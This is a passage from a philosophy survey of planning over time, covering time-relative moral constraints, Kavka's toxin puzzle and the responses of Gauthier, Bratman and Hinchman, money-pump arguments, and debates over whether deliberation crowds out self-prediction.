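A time-relative view can therefore rank two rules. The agent must first rule out every act that violates a constraint now. Among the acts that remain, she should choose the one that will lead to the fewest violations later. The killer may then have to leave town or turn himself in to the police, but he can't shoot the bookkeeper. If the second rule could outweigh the first, a bad enough forecast would once again permit the murder.

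### The argument from consistency

Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, defends the opposite view. If someone must violate a few rules now to keep from violating more later, and the later ones are at least as strict, Côté thinks they have a duty to violate the few. The duty is supposed to follow from widely accepted conditions on consistent choice.

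One can reconstruct such an argument by supposing that Sylvia's promise to César is due on Monday and her other two a week later.

1. Sylvia will break either one promise on Monday or two the following week, and nothing she can do would avoid both.
2. On Sunday, when all of these breaches are still in the future, she ought to plan on breaking only one promise.
3. If nothing changes overnight except the date, she ought to do on Monday what she rightly planned on Sunday.

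So on Monday she ought to break her promise to César. If the premises hold for rights in general, the same reasoning leads to Côté's duty.

A time-relative view can accept the first two premises but has to reject the third. On Sunday no breach is present, so Sylvia follows the rule about future breaches and plans to let César down. On Monday that breach is present and the other two are still in the future, so she must keep her promise to him. Strotz found the same reversal in people who weight years by their distance from the present. If each later violation counts β times as much as a present one, Sylvia compares β with 2β on Sunday and plans on the single breach. On Monday she compares 1 with 2β and drops the plan if β is below 1/2. Under the ordered rules, later violations never outweigh a present one, which amounts to a β of zero.

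Defenders of the time-relative view could instead reject the second premise and refuse to compare future violations. But then Sylvia would have no reason to take harmless precautions on Sunday, and Hammerton's objection would apply again.

They would do better to attack the third premise directly. An ordinary constraint already gives different people different aims, since the nephew must avoid one murder and James must avoid two others. A time-relative constraint treats Sylvia on Monday and Sylvia a week later much like two people, each answerable for her own conduct. In that case, more than the date has changed on Monday, because breaking the promise is now something she would be doing. The drawback is that by following her rule she ends up breaking two promises when she could have broken one.

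They can also question whether consistency matters as much when different people bear the losses. *One-by-One* (Steuwer, 2020) describes parents who could move to the city to get a child treated for a painful disability. The child would lose friends and the pleasures of the countryside, but the parents may move if the benefits to the child outweigh these losses. If the losses fall on a healthy sibling instead, the parents can't simply add up the two children's benefits and losses.

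The spender moves money between weeks of her own life, whereas the killer would move death from five people to a sixth, the bookkeeper, who gains nothing. It makes no difference to the bookkeeper that one man would have committed all the murders. Steuwer, in *Constraints You and Your Victims*, bases constraints on the relation between an agent and each would-be victim, and argues that this explains why people may not minimise their own violations. But César doesn't gain from the promises to Asha and Beth either, and it still seems right to let him down so that those promises are kept. Anyone who defends constraints in this way needs to explain why promises are different.

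We can answer the killer without settling this, because his case does not meet the first premise. He can avoid all six killings. The plan to kill nobody is best on both Sunday and Monday, so consistency gives him no reason to shoot. The argument applies to him only if his forecast counts as a fixed fact that he must plan around.

### A bomb that is already ticking

The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a bystander and puts the body over it. He can't take back what he has done, and he doesn't have to predict his own choices, because the bomb will go off without any further act of his. Kamm thinks it would be wrong for him to shoot, and she uses the case to argue against the idea that constraints rest on each agent's concern with what he himself does. If his aim is to avoid being a killer, he ought to prefer killing one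 person to killing five.

Portmore replies that it depends on what the man should count. If he counts the people he will have killed, shooting reduces the number from five to one. But Portmore thinks the relevant wrong is treating someone as a mere means, which is roughly using a person for one's own ends without her consent, when she could reasonably refuse it. The man did this to the five when he planted the bomb, whether or not it goes off, so shooting the bystander would raise the number of people he has treated this way from five to six.

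Hammerton takes a similar view of when such wrongs occur. Someone who programs a drone to kill plausibly does wrong when they release it, not days later when it finds its victim. On this view, too, the bomber has already wronged the five, and shooting would only add another wrong.

Portmore uses a poisoning case to show that this isn't simply a wish for clean hands. One cubic centimetre of a slow poison is enough to kill. One poisoner has given Valentino two, and another, Yasmin, has given Vladimir and Vasily one each. The first poisoner then receives two cubic centimetres of antidote, which neutralises an equal amount of poison. He can save Valentino and avoid becoming a murderer, or save Yasmin's two victims. Portmore sees no reason why he shouldn't save the two. Others may feel that he owes the antidote to his own victim first, but that would be a duty to rescue Valentino by harmless means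 and wouldn't permit him to hurt a third person.

Kamm's own explanation is that people are inviolable, meaning that their moral status protects them from certain treatment. Bruns adds that the bystander has this status whoever planted the bomb, so the bomber has no more right to shoot than anyone else. Portmore objects that the same reasoning would bar the man with three neighbours from breaking one promise to keep two. A defender could say that promises bind only those who make them and need a separate explanation, but Portmore doubts that anyone can clearly separate such special duties from general bans. For example, if a man locks someone in a room without water and she dies, he may have broken either the general ban on killing or a special duty to a person who depended on him.

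The table shows what each rule implies in the three cases. The last column assumes that each approach extends to promises.

| Rule | Five jobs next week | Bomb already planted | One promise today or two next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise your own killings or breaches, taking your forecast as fixed | shoot the bookkeeper | shoot the bystander | break today's |
| The same, but treat your later choices as open | don't shoot | shoot the bystander | break today's |
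| Portmore's priority on not using people as mere means | don't shoot | don't shoot | break today's |
| Never violate a constraint now, then take harmless precautions | don't shoot | don't shoot | keep today's |
| Respect each victim's inviolable status | don't shoot | don't shoot | keep today's, according to Portmore |

Only Portmore's view gives the intuitive answer in every column. It does so partly by setting a different threshold for each wrong. Avoiding five later broken promises justifies breaking one now, but it takes avoiding dozens of later murders to justify committing one. That may be correct, but the answers then depend on judgements about how much each wrong matters, not only on the aim of minimising wrongs.

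### "They are getting close to my price"

In *Preempting Oneself*, the legal scholar Leo Katz (1999) starts from the law on preventing other people's wrongs. A person may use force against an attack under way, but many people think she may not shoot someone who has done nothing yet, however reliably statistics predict that he will attack. Katz assumes this limit and asks what it implies for someone who foresees that he himself will do wrong.

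Katz quotes an argument by Robert Nozick that the limit doesn't depend on probability. Suppose a country is about to use a new device that has a 5% chance of conquering its neighbour. The neighbour is allowed to strike first. It isn't allowed to if the country is only growing stronger and there is a 5% chance that it will attack within ten years. In the first case the countdown has started, as with the bomb, while in the second someone still has to decide to attack, as with the killer's five jobs.

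Even when a first strike is permissible, its target is the country that poses the threat. By the same reasoning, the killer would be entitled to lock himself up, but not to shoot a bookkeeper who threatens nobody.

Katz's main example is about Arthur MacArthur, the father of General Douglas MacArthur. When Arthur was an army captain in New Orleans, a cotton broker offered him a large sum of cash and a night with a beautiful woman in return for the illegal use of army transport. He handed the money to the Treasury and asked Washington to relieve him of his command, explaining, "They are getting close to my price." Katz imagines that MacArthur's superiors refuse, and that MacArthur deliberately commits a minor offence so that they will transfer him as punishment.

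Katz thinks a person probably shouldn't break a rule once to keep himself from breaking it five times, although his life as a whole might look better if he did. To explain this, Katz imagines a man who tortures a child early in life and later saves ten people at terrible risk to himself. Suppose this man's moral record is better overall than that of a bystander who does neither. A third man learns that he will get the chance to save ten people only if he first tortures a child. He must refuse, but if he tortures the child and then saves the ten, his record will also be better than the bystander's. Katz calls this the gateway sin paradox. Deontologists refuse to trade certain wrongs for later benefits when deciding what to do, but they have to add up good and bad acts when judging a whole life.

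The third man also has to trust a forecast when he tortures the child, because if his courage fails him later, he will have tortured a child for nothing. MacArthur's offence is much easier to accept, because it harms almost nobody and he bears the main burden himself. Katz treats Professor Procrastinate the same way and concludes that the professor shouldn't turn down the work. But declining a review probably doesn't wrong anyone, and if it doesn't, it isn't a gateway sin.

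### When precautions fail

Suppose MacArthur commits no offence, keeps asking for a transfer, and finally takes the bribe. Katz asks whether his efforts to avoid the temptation excuse him, and tests the idea with a hypothetical scientist, Dr. Yu. Yu wants to turn a herb that makes people violent into a life-saving drug, and he can best learn how by experiencing its effects. He hires reliable bodyguards, takes the herb and goes to a party, where he throws a sharp object at a screaming child, intending to kill. The guards deflect it.

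Yu had good reasons for taking the herb and took great care. But he was sane and acted voluntarily when he threw the object, so he is legally guilty of attempted murder. If his precautions excuse him, similar precautions should also excuse a man born with the same temper who hires guards. It is then hard to condemn a man who can't afford guards and tries therapy, electroshock and brain surgery instead, even if he eventually kills someone. Yet that man is an ordinary criminal who tried to control himself and failed.

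By contrast, Katz imagines a soldier who spurs himself on by pretending that the enemy he is lawfully shooting at is an officer he hates. The soldier briefly has a murderer's state of mind, but it would be absurd to convict him. Katz believes there is a line between these cases but can't say where it lies. He thinks MacArthur is closer to the man with the temper, so perhaps MacArthur should be convicted.

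The difference between the bomb and the five jobs also applies to MacArthur. Hammerton blames a broken promise on the earlier act that made it impossible to keep. On the same principle, someone who could not have foreseen the problem and took every reasonable care might not be to blame at all. MacArthur's requests for a transfer count in his favour as precautions, but he could still refuse the bribe when the broker came back.

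## The toxin puzzle: can one intend what one expects not to do?

MacArthur could resolve to refuse the bribe, but he doubted he would keep the resolution. In the toxin puzzle, a woman would earn a fortune just for making a resolution, but she can't make it because she sees that she will have no reason to keep it.

### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire with a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. He offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has that intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, and she will then be free to change her mind.

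She would willingly be ill for a day for a million dollars. At first she plans to take the money and leave the toxin alone, but then she realises that anyone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Planning to intend tonight and change her mind in the morning fails too. The billionaire's contract forbids her to bind herself, for example by signing away all her money to a political party she dislikes unless she drinks. It also forbids her to hire a hypnotist or make herself forget the facts. As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin.

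Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, not a command people give themselves. If it were a command, the woman would only need to watch the clock and give it at midnight. The million dollars gives her a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. So she can't form the intention just because having it would benefit her, any more than she can form a belief for that reason.

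### The check she has to pass

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. By tomorrow afternoon she will have the money or not, whatever she does then.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. She knows this tonight.
4. She can't intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
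5. So she can't form the intention or win the money.

Under the rule in the fourth step, whether the woman can form an intention tonight depends on what she expects to do tomorrow. Philosophers word this rule in several ways. In a version Levy mentions, nobody can intend to do what she knows she won't do. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, holds that a rational planner at least implicitly supposes that carrying out the plan will be rationally permissible when the time comes. The woman seems to fail both versions.

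The woman's forecast differs from the spender's and the dieter's. The spender broke her cap when she forecast a frugal month and then overspent, but this woman harms nobody by not drinking the toxin. Her later refusal is a problem only because she can foresee it. She also can't make herself drink by believing that she will. A dieter who trusts herself has a reason to skip the cake, since eating it would damage that trust. But once the money is in the bank, the woman's earlier belief that she would drink gives her no reason to do so.

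### Three agents and one tree

Suppose she values the million at 100 and the illness at −1. If she doesn't intend at midnight to drink the toxin, she gets 0. If she does, she gets 100 and then chooses either to drink it, which leaves her with 99, or to pour it away, which leaves her with 100.

| Agent | At midnight | In the afternoon | Result | Price of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | intends to drink and wrongly expects to | pours it away | 100 | works only while her forecast is false |
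| Sophisticated | foresees that she would pour it away, so can't intend to drink | has no reason to drink | 0 | loses a fortune by being right about herself |
| Resolute | intends to drink and rightly expects to | drinks | 99 | suffers a day of illness that no longer gains her anything |

The naive agent does best, but probably only once. If ten billionaires made the same offer one after another and she learned from the first, she would make 100 in total, while the resolute agent would make 990. A sophisticated agent would still make nothing, because she would know that she would not drink the tenth toxin and could reason backward from there to the first. If the offers had no known end, even she might drink, for the same reason that a dieter refuses cake. Pouring one toxin away would make her doubt that she would drink the next, which could cost her the next million.

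Nobody can decide to be naive in order to win, either. As Levy explains, Kavka's argument implies that someone who understands the offer can't consider only what she wants tonight, because she can't help thinking about what she will want tomorrow.

### Keeping a plan that has paid

David Gauthier thinks the woman can intend to drink, because drinking would be rational. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help him only if she expects help in return, and she can tell whether he means what he says. But he is about to retire to Florida, so once she has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping her. If he always chooses what is best for him from the time of the choice onward, he can't sincerely assure her that he will help, so he has to harvest alone.

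Gauthier concludes that this farmer has misunderstood his reasons, because the farmer wants his life to go as well as possible and his way of deciding makes it go worse. Gauthier proposes that an agent should keep a commitment if making and keeping it leaves him at least as well off as he would have been without any commitment. Otherwise, he should do whatever is best at the time of acting. The table applies this test to several of Gauthier's examples, with invented numbers.

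| Commitment | Making and keeping it | Making no commitment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the neighbour after she has helped | 2 | 0 | keep |
| Drink the toxin after the money arrives | 99 | 0 | keep |
| Pay $100 for something worth $120, when $50 would have been enough | 20 | 0 | keep |
| Meet someone tomorrow, having forgotten about preparing for a vital interview | −10 | 0 | drop |
| Let a shared lane decay if a neighbour stops helping with repairs, and he stops anyway | 0 | 1 | drop |

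In the third case, the buyer could have offered a lower price, but Gauthier compares the deal with making no offer at all. Nobody would sell to a buyer who paid only if he still thought his price was the lowest the seller would have accepted.

The last case is a threat. The threatener would rather repair the lane alone than do without it, so carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. By this test, rational people can give sincere assurances but can't make sincere threats of this kind. This result was awkward for Gauthier, who had earlier defended the rationality of deterrence.

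Gauthier knows that many people think it mad to drink the toxin when the money is already in the bank. But they would probably agree to spend a night strapped to a couch, with a tube timed to deliver the toxin in the morning, if the billionaire accepted that as proof. Gauthier thinks it would be better to decide to drink the toxin and avoid the bad night, and that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

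The comparison with the couch shows that the million is worth drinking the toxin for. It doesn't show that the woman should drink once she has the million and nobody can make her drink. The test may also reassure her, because it lets her drop the plan if the scanner breaks and no money arrives. Drinking would then leave her at −1 instead of 0.

### Whether a good plan makes each step good

Levy agrees that intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither, and that the intention is rational, but denies that drinking is therefore rational. Intending to drink and then changing one's mind would be better than both. Gauthier answers that nobody can plan this, because a person who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink.

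Levy then argues that even the best available plan may include an irrational step. Gauthier judges a plan by comparing its outcome with that of the rival plan. Levy thinks that, to be consistent, Gauthier should judge an act in the same way, against the rival act, and in the afternoon pouring the toxin away is better by 1. Gauthier would reject this argument because he denies that anyone should judge the act on its own. But Levy is right that Gauthier needs a further argument for this, because a plan's benefits don't automatically make every part of it rational.

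Parfit (2001) tests Gauthier's approach with a case where the stakes are much higher. A man lives among people who make threats, and protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. By bad luck, a threatener has a momentary lapse and says she will blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. According to a principle that Gauthier once held, it would be rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier later revised the principle to cover only dispositions that the agent has reason to think made his life go better. Under the revised principle, the man no longer has to keep the coconut and die, but the woman should still drink the toxin.

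### Separability

Edward McClennen, whose *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice, rejects a more general principle called separability. Separability requires an agent to make each later choice as if the decision problem began there. Under this principle, the woman's afternoon choice has only two branches, worth −1 if she drinks and 0 if she doesn't. The million doesn't affect the comparison because she keeps it either way. A resolute agent also considers that she is partway through a plan worth 99, which she could adopt only because she would finish it.

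In Haviv's example, the planner at state y had a good reason to remember the branch she had escaped, because the repair crew was still busy there. In the toxin case, nothing that can still happen depends on last night's plan, so it is harder to explain why she should still follow it.

McClennen looks for the explanation in a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. The woman at midnight needs the woman in the afternoon to drink, and both are better off with 99 than with 0. Bratman objects that a bargain requires each side to be able to respond to what the other does. The neighbour who helped with the harvest could at least complain if the help wasn't returned, but by the afternoon the midnight self is no longer around to respond if the later self doesn't drink.

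Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also raise the worry that strong resolution leaves the agent too little to do at the time of action, "like a machine that is locked into the plan". This is a little unfair to Gauthier's version, since an agent who applies his test has to consider whether the plan has left her better off. But her preferences at that moment don't determine what she does, and for critics this makes her look like a machine.

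### Would she be glad afterwards?

Bratman wants to explain why people should stand by a resolution when they are tempted without also telling them to drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he proposes a no-regret condition. As Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, states it, someone who forms an intention must expect that:

- if she follows through, she won't regret it;
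- if she doesn't follow through, she will regret it.

The filmgoer with one coupon meets this condition if she resolves to wait for the best film. In week 3 she will be tempted to settle for a lesser film, but after week 4 she will be glad if she waited and sorry if she didn't. The woman with the toxin meets neither clause, because she will regret a day of pointless illness if she drinks and will regret nothing if she doesn't. Both women will prefer to drop their plans when the time comes to act, but only the filmgoer will later see that preference as a mistake.

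The condition also leads to a sensible choice in Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A man wears a device that sends electric current through his body. Each week he can raise the current by one of 1,000 steps and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so one more step always seems worth taking. If he takes them all, he will have $10 million and be in excruciating pain. A man who plans to stop at step 50 will want to go on when he gets there. But if wanting to go on is enough to change his plan once, it will be enough every time, and he will end up regretting it, so he should stop there as planned.

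Bratman doesn't say that people must always avoid regret, because regret can be misguided. Gauthier can therefore reply that someone who really believes drinking was a fair exchange for her million may lie in bed feeling ill and regret nothing. Whether she regrets drinking depends partly on whether she thinks it was rational, and the no-regret condition was supposed to help determine whether it was.

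### When thinking again costs more than drinking

Hinchman gives a counterexample to Bratman's condition. Suppose the woman must give an important lecture tomorrow afternoon and has just thought of a serious objection to her argument. If she reconsiders in the morning whether to drink the toxin, she will lose time she badly needs. The illness won't begin until after the lecture. If the distraction would be three times as bad for her as the illness, she does better to drink without reconsidering.

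She now meets Bratman's condition. She won't regret following through, and if she reopens the question and doesn't drink, she will regret the damage to her lecture. She can even correctly forecast that she will drink. Yet Hinchman thinks she still can't form the intention. To show this, he replaces the lecture with a second billionaire, who offers another million if she keeps her intention until noon without reconsidering it, which just creates a second toxin puzzle. In each version, she has a reason not to reconsider but no reason to drink. She also wouldn't regret almost anything else she had to do to avoid reopening the question.

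This verdict is open to doubt, and Hinchman took the opposite view in 2003. An intention may require only that the lecturer can see that she will drink and that drinking on autopilot will be better than the alternative. The second billionaire makes Hinchman's case look stronger because his offer, like the first billionaire's, is for an intention, whereas the lecture is an ordinary reason to leave a question closed.

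Hinchman's own account rests on trust. Someone who follows through on an intention without reopening the question trusts the earlier self who formed it. To intend something is therefore to invite one's later self to trust one's present self, and a person can do this only if she doesn't expect to justifiably regret that trust. Hinchman calls this "trust regret". It differs from regretting the act, because an act can turn out badly even when the trust was sound. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) expresses it as the question "How could I have trusted that intention?"

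A dieter may know that if she reconsidered her diet during a craving, she would distrust her plan and decide to eat the cake. But the craving will pass, and then she will be glad she trusted the plan. The woman in the toxin puzzle will see just as clearly the next day that she had no reason to drink the toxin, so her distrust of the plan to drink it won't pass.

Hinchman also denies that people must expect to succeed in order to intend. They only have to believe that their intention makes it sensible for their later selves to follow through. A filmgoer with a long record of giving in could therefore still intend to wait for the best film. The table shows where the conditions lead to different conclusions.

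| Intention | Does she expect to carry it out? | Does she meet Bratman's no-regret condition? | Is she free of expected trust regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the best film, with a good record | yes | yes | yes |
| Wait for the best film, with a bad record | no | yes | yes |
| Drink the toxin | no | no | no |
| Drink the toxin, when thinking again would ruin her lecture | yes | yes | no |

If a rule requires a sincere intention, whether someone can satisfy it can depend on which condition for intending the person checking it applies. Under the belief condition, a bad record of following through can prevent her from intending at all. She can still intend under Hinchman's condition, but her intention is then weak evidence of what she will do.

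### Selling the same ticket twice

Philosophers and economists often argue that people who don't stick to their plans must be irrational because others can exploit them. Suppose the filmgoer has a ticket for the week-3 film, worth 8. In week 2, a dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket to the week-4 film, worth 13, for an immediate fee of 1. With β = 1/2, she values her own ticket at 4 and the exchange at 6.5 − 1 = 5.5, so she accepts. In week 3, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for another fee of 1. Reversing it gives her 8 − 1 = 7 immediately, while she values waiting for the week-4 film at 6.5, so she accepts again. She has now paid 2 and holds her original ticket.

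This happens only if she is naive. A sophisticated filmgoer foresees the second exchange and calculates that the first is worth −1 + ½ × (8 − 1) = 2.5 to her, less than the 4 she already has. She refuses, pays nothing and sees the film worth 8. A resolute filmgoer pays for the first exchange, refuses the second and gets 13 − 1 = 12. Both avoid the loss, but the sophisticated filmgoer gives up the best film to do so. The naive filmgoer gets 6, the lowest result, although the naive agent got the highest in the toxin case.

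Foresight does not always protect an agent from exploitation. The best-known exploitation argument, the money pump of Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes (1955), concerns a person with cyclic preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to trade his computer for one he prefers. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends with the computer he started with and $97.

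Variants by Rabinowicz (2000) and Dougherty (2014) also catch people who see the offers coming. Suppose Alex knows that the dealer will call exactly three times and always offer the computer he prefers to the one he then has. He can work backward:

- **Third call:** he will accept, whatever he has by then.
- **Second call:** if he refuses, he will still move one step round the circle at the third call. If he accepts, he will move two steps in all. He prefers the result of the second step to that of the first, so he will accept.
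- **First call:** if he refuses, he will accept the other two offers and finish with A and $98. If he accepts, he will finish with C and $97, which he prefers.

So he makes all three trades and loses $3, although he foresaw everything. If he were resolute, he could refuse every offer and keep C and $100. But he would need a reason to settle on that plan, because for every plan there is another he prefers.

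Philosophers disagree about what such losses prove. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) treats exploitation arguments as conditional advice. Someone who wants to be able to make her decisions separately, rather than as a unified whole, should have preferences that nobody can exploit, but this doesn't show that other preferences are irrational in themselves. The paper also describes Isaac Levi's more sceptical view that exploitation arguments have no force when the choices are spread over time.

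Economists have used similar arguments to defend expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Etchart (2002) replies that these arguments rest on unstated assumptions that people may reject, so someone who departs from the theory can still choose consistently over time. The example of the resolute filmgoer supports a limited version of this reply. Her preferences change in week 3 just as the naive filmgoer's do, but the dealer can't sell her the same ticket twice.

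### Can a person decide to be resolute?

Suppose the woman with the toxin has read Gauthier and wants to become resolute by midnight. She can't do this just by resolving to be resolute tomorrow, because that resolution is another intention about tomorrow and has to pass the same check. If she has always dropped plans once they no longer benefited her, she should expect to drop this one.

Gauthier would say that nothing in her nature stops her. He argues that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do, as her abilities and character may. She can drink, and she would if she thought she had sufficient reason. So she needs an argument rather than training. If she is convinced that she has a reason to finish a plan that has made her rich, she can expect to drink tomorrow, and so she can form the intention tonight. But the argument has to convince her on its merits. She can't accept it at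 11 p.m. just because doing so is worth a million dollars. As Levy points out, the usefulness of a principle doesn't show that it is true.

People can also keep plans out of habit, without relying on any theory. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, emphasises cases in which someone's habits lead her not to reconsider an intention, without her deliberating about whether to reconsider it. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, suggests that a person who intends something expects her later self to be "swept along" by the story she is living out. Kavka similarly allows that a promise to oneself could help a person who takes pride in never releasing herself from one.

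People can build a habit of keeping their plans over years because it helps them with ordinary things like diets, savings and neighbours. So a person can apparently acquire resoluteness in advance, but can't produce it at midnight if she lacks it. Even a good habit of this kind may not win her the million, because most sensible people make an exception for plans that have lost their point, and drinking the toxin loses its point at 10 a.m. Someone who would drink anyway either accepts a principle like Gauthier's or keeps her plans so rigidly that she would also miss the vital interview.

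The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that superstition might win someone the million dollars that a clear-headed person would not get. Many people might dwell on the fear that keeping the money without drinking the toxin would jinx them. They would then expect to drink it and could easily intend to. Nobody can consciously plan to use this method, and it doesn't make drinking rational.

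## Newcomb's problem with a side bet: forecasting a choice while making it

The woman in the toxin puzzle forecasts at midnight whether she will drink the toxin the next afternoon. Some philosophers think that in the afternoon, while she is still deciding, she can't assign a probability, such as 70%, to drinking it. Their view matters because some rules of rational choice require an agent to forecast the choice she is making.

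### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims in Isaac Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. One is that a person who is choosing can't be certain which option she will choose. The stronger claim is that she can't assign any probabilities to her options.

The main argument for the stronger claim is about betting. Many philosophers measure how strongly someone believes something by the bets she would accept. If she is equally willing to buy or sell a bet for 90 that pays 200 if it rains, her probability of rain is 90/200, or 45%. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that this measure fails for the options a person is choosing between. Suppose it is Saturday, and the worker values going to the film at 4 more than writing her report. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if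 she writes the report. She would gain 5, so she buys the bet, writes the report and collects. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but she would gain only 2, so she refuses it and goes to the film. We therefore can't infer from the ratio how likely she thinks she is to write.

Levi's version leads to the stranger result that rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Suppose someone offers the worker a bet that pays 100 if she goes to the film, which she already prefers to writing the report. She can choose the film and the bet together, so she loses nothing by paying up to 100 for the bet. By the betting measure, she is therefore certain that she will go to the film. Levi also holds that an act isn't an option for a person who is certain she won't do it. Writing the report would then not be an option, and neither would any inferior act in any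 decision. Levi avoids this result by refusing to assign probabilities to the options.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, explains that the worker could have such probabilities without contradicting herself, but that they would not help her decide. Spohn similarly argues that people choose the option they like best, regardless of how probable it is that they will choose it.

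Rabinowicz replies that being willing to buy a bet together with an act is different from being willing to buy the bet alone. If the worker has any doubt that she will go to the film, she would be foolish to pay 100 for a chance of getting 100 back. Levi answers that she can't have this doubt, because she controls both the bet and the act and chooses them as a pair. That seems right about his example, but then the price she will pay shows what she wants rather than what she expects. Rabinowicz similarly concludes that offering her a bet gives her a new reason to act, and so changes the probability the bet was meant to measure.

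Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't have this effect. Before the worker learns whether she will buy or sell, she agrees on a price for a bet that pays 100 if she writes the report. Suppose she thinks she is 70% likely to write it. At a price of 70, buying and selling are both worth zero on average. At 60, she would lose 10 on average if she had to sell. If she has no idea which side she will be on and guards against the worse one, she accepts only 70. The agreement gives her no reason to write the report or not to write it, so it doesn't affect the forecast. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare in practice.

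These probabilities may also save effort, since someone who thinks she is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option needn't consider it at length. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) describes the larger role that the philosopher Jim Joyce gives them. In Joyce's model, a person's confidence that she will decide on an act rises as the act comes to look better to her, and she has decided when she is certain. Beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true, so this isn't wishful thinking. Joyce agrees with Levi, however, that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." He also thinks that a person may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deciding. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, since Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't.

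### Gaps in what a person believes

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the slogan altogether. One objection is that an agent who can't give probabilities to his own choices can't give them to some other events either. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't give a probability to going to Iraq, he can't give one to his wife's worrying. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could give a probability to the man's choice when he can't, since he knows more about his own mind than they do.

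Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Reporting her view as 75% would be misleading, and there is no other number to report. A person making a decision is in a similar position.

Liu and Price also give a deeper reason, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining considers whether it is raining, rather than examining her own mind. In the same way, she answers "What am I going to do now?" by considering what to do. In their example, the owner of a guesthouse asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If both questions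 are about today, the second only repeats the first.

This is a partial defence of Levi. The guest's phone could estimate from his past orders that he is 80% likely to have toast, and he may remember what he expected last night. Liu and Price accept that both are possible, but deny that he can form a new forecast of today's order from the evidence while he is still deciding. He could presumably read the phone's estimate and believe it, so their defence depends on a fairly narrow definition of predicting his own choice.

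Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, objects that Hájek considers only easy choices, such as which wine to order. Vavova applies Marušić's argument about the marathon runner to a woman who is thinking of becoming a philosopher and knows that, at every stage, women are more likely than men to drop out. Like the runner, she should use the figures to plan the support she will need, not treat them as odds on something outside her control. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not make it impossible.

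### Forecasts of later choices

Even if Levi is right, his argument applies only to the choice a person is making now. He allows her to predict her own later choices just as she predicts other people's. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made the same exception in the 1920s, noting that a person can treat "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a question of fact. So the spender may forecast in week 1 the choice that comes in week 4, and Professor Procrastinate may forecast next week's choice when she answers the student.

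The betting argument may also apply to forecasts of later choices. If the spender were offered a bet in week 1 that she will spend nothing in week 4, the bet would give her a reason to spend nothing. Rabinowicz suggests imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she accepts it, so that it can't influence her later. This doesn't work for a bet on a choice she is making now, at least if she decides on the bet and the act at the same time, because she has no time to forget the bet.

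Anything that depends on the present choice also loses its probability. Suppose the spender would be 90% likely to overspend in week 2 if she spent 160 now, and 20% likely if she spent 80. If she also put her overall chance of overspending in week 2 at 55%, that would imply a 50% chance that she spends 160 now. Under the stronger claim, she can't have that overall figure while she is deciding. She can still keep the 90% and the 20%, which are all a sophisticated agent needs, because she compares what would follow each possible first step.

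### Being certain and still having to choose

Levi's argument relies on the premise that nobody has a choice about something she is certain she won't do. Hieronymi gives reasons to doubt this in her 2026 draft by separating what is certain from what a person can't influence. Someone may have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever she decides. The outcome is uncertain, but she can only plan around it. Someone else may be certain that she will accept a job. She would be foolish to plan around that as if it would happen by itself, because she still has to accept the job.

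An opponent could say that the agent is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi answers by imagining a woman considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgment, so she is sure too. But the decision is momentous, and she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to suspend her belief in the forecast. If anything, she becomes more confident that her friend knows her well.

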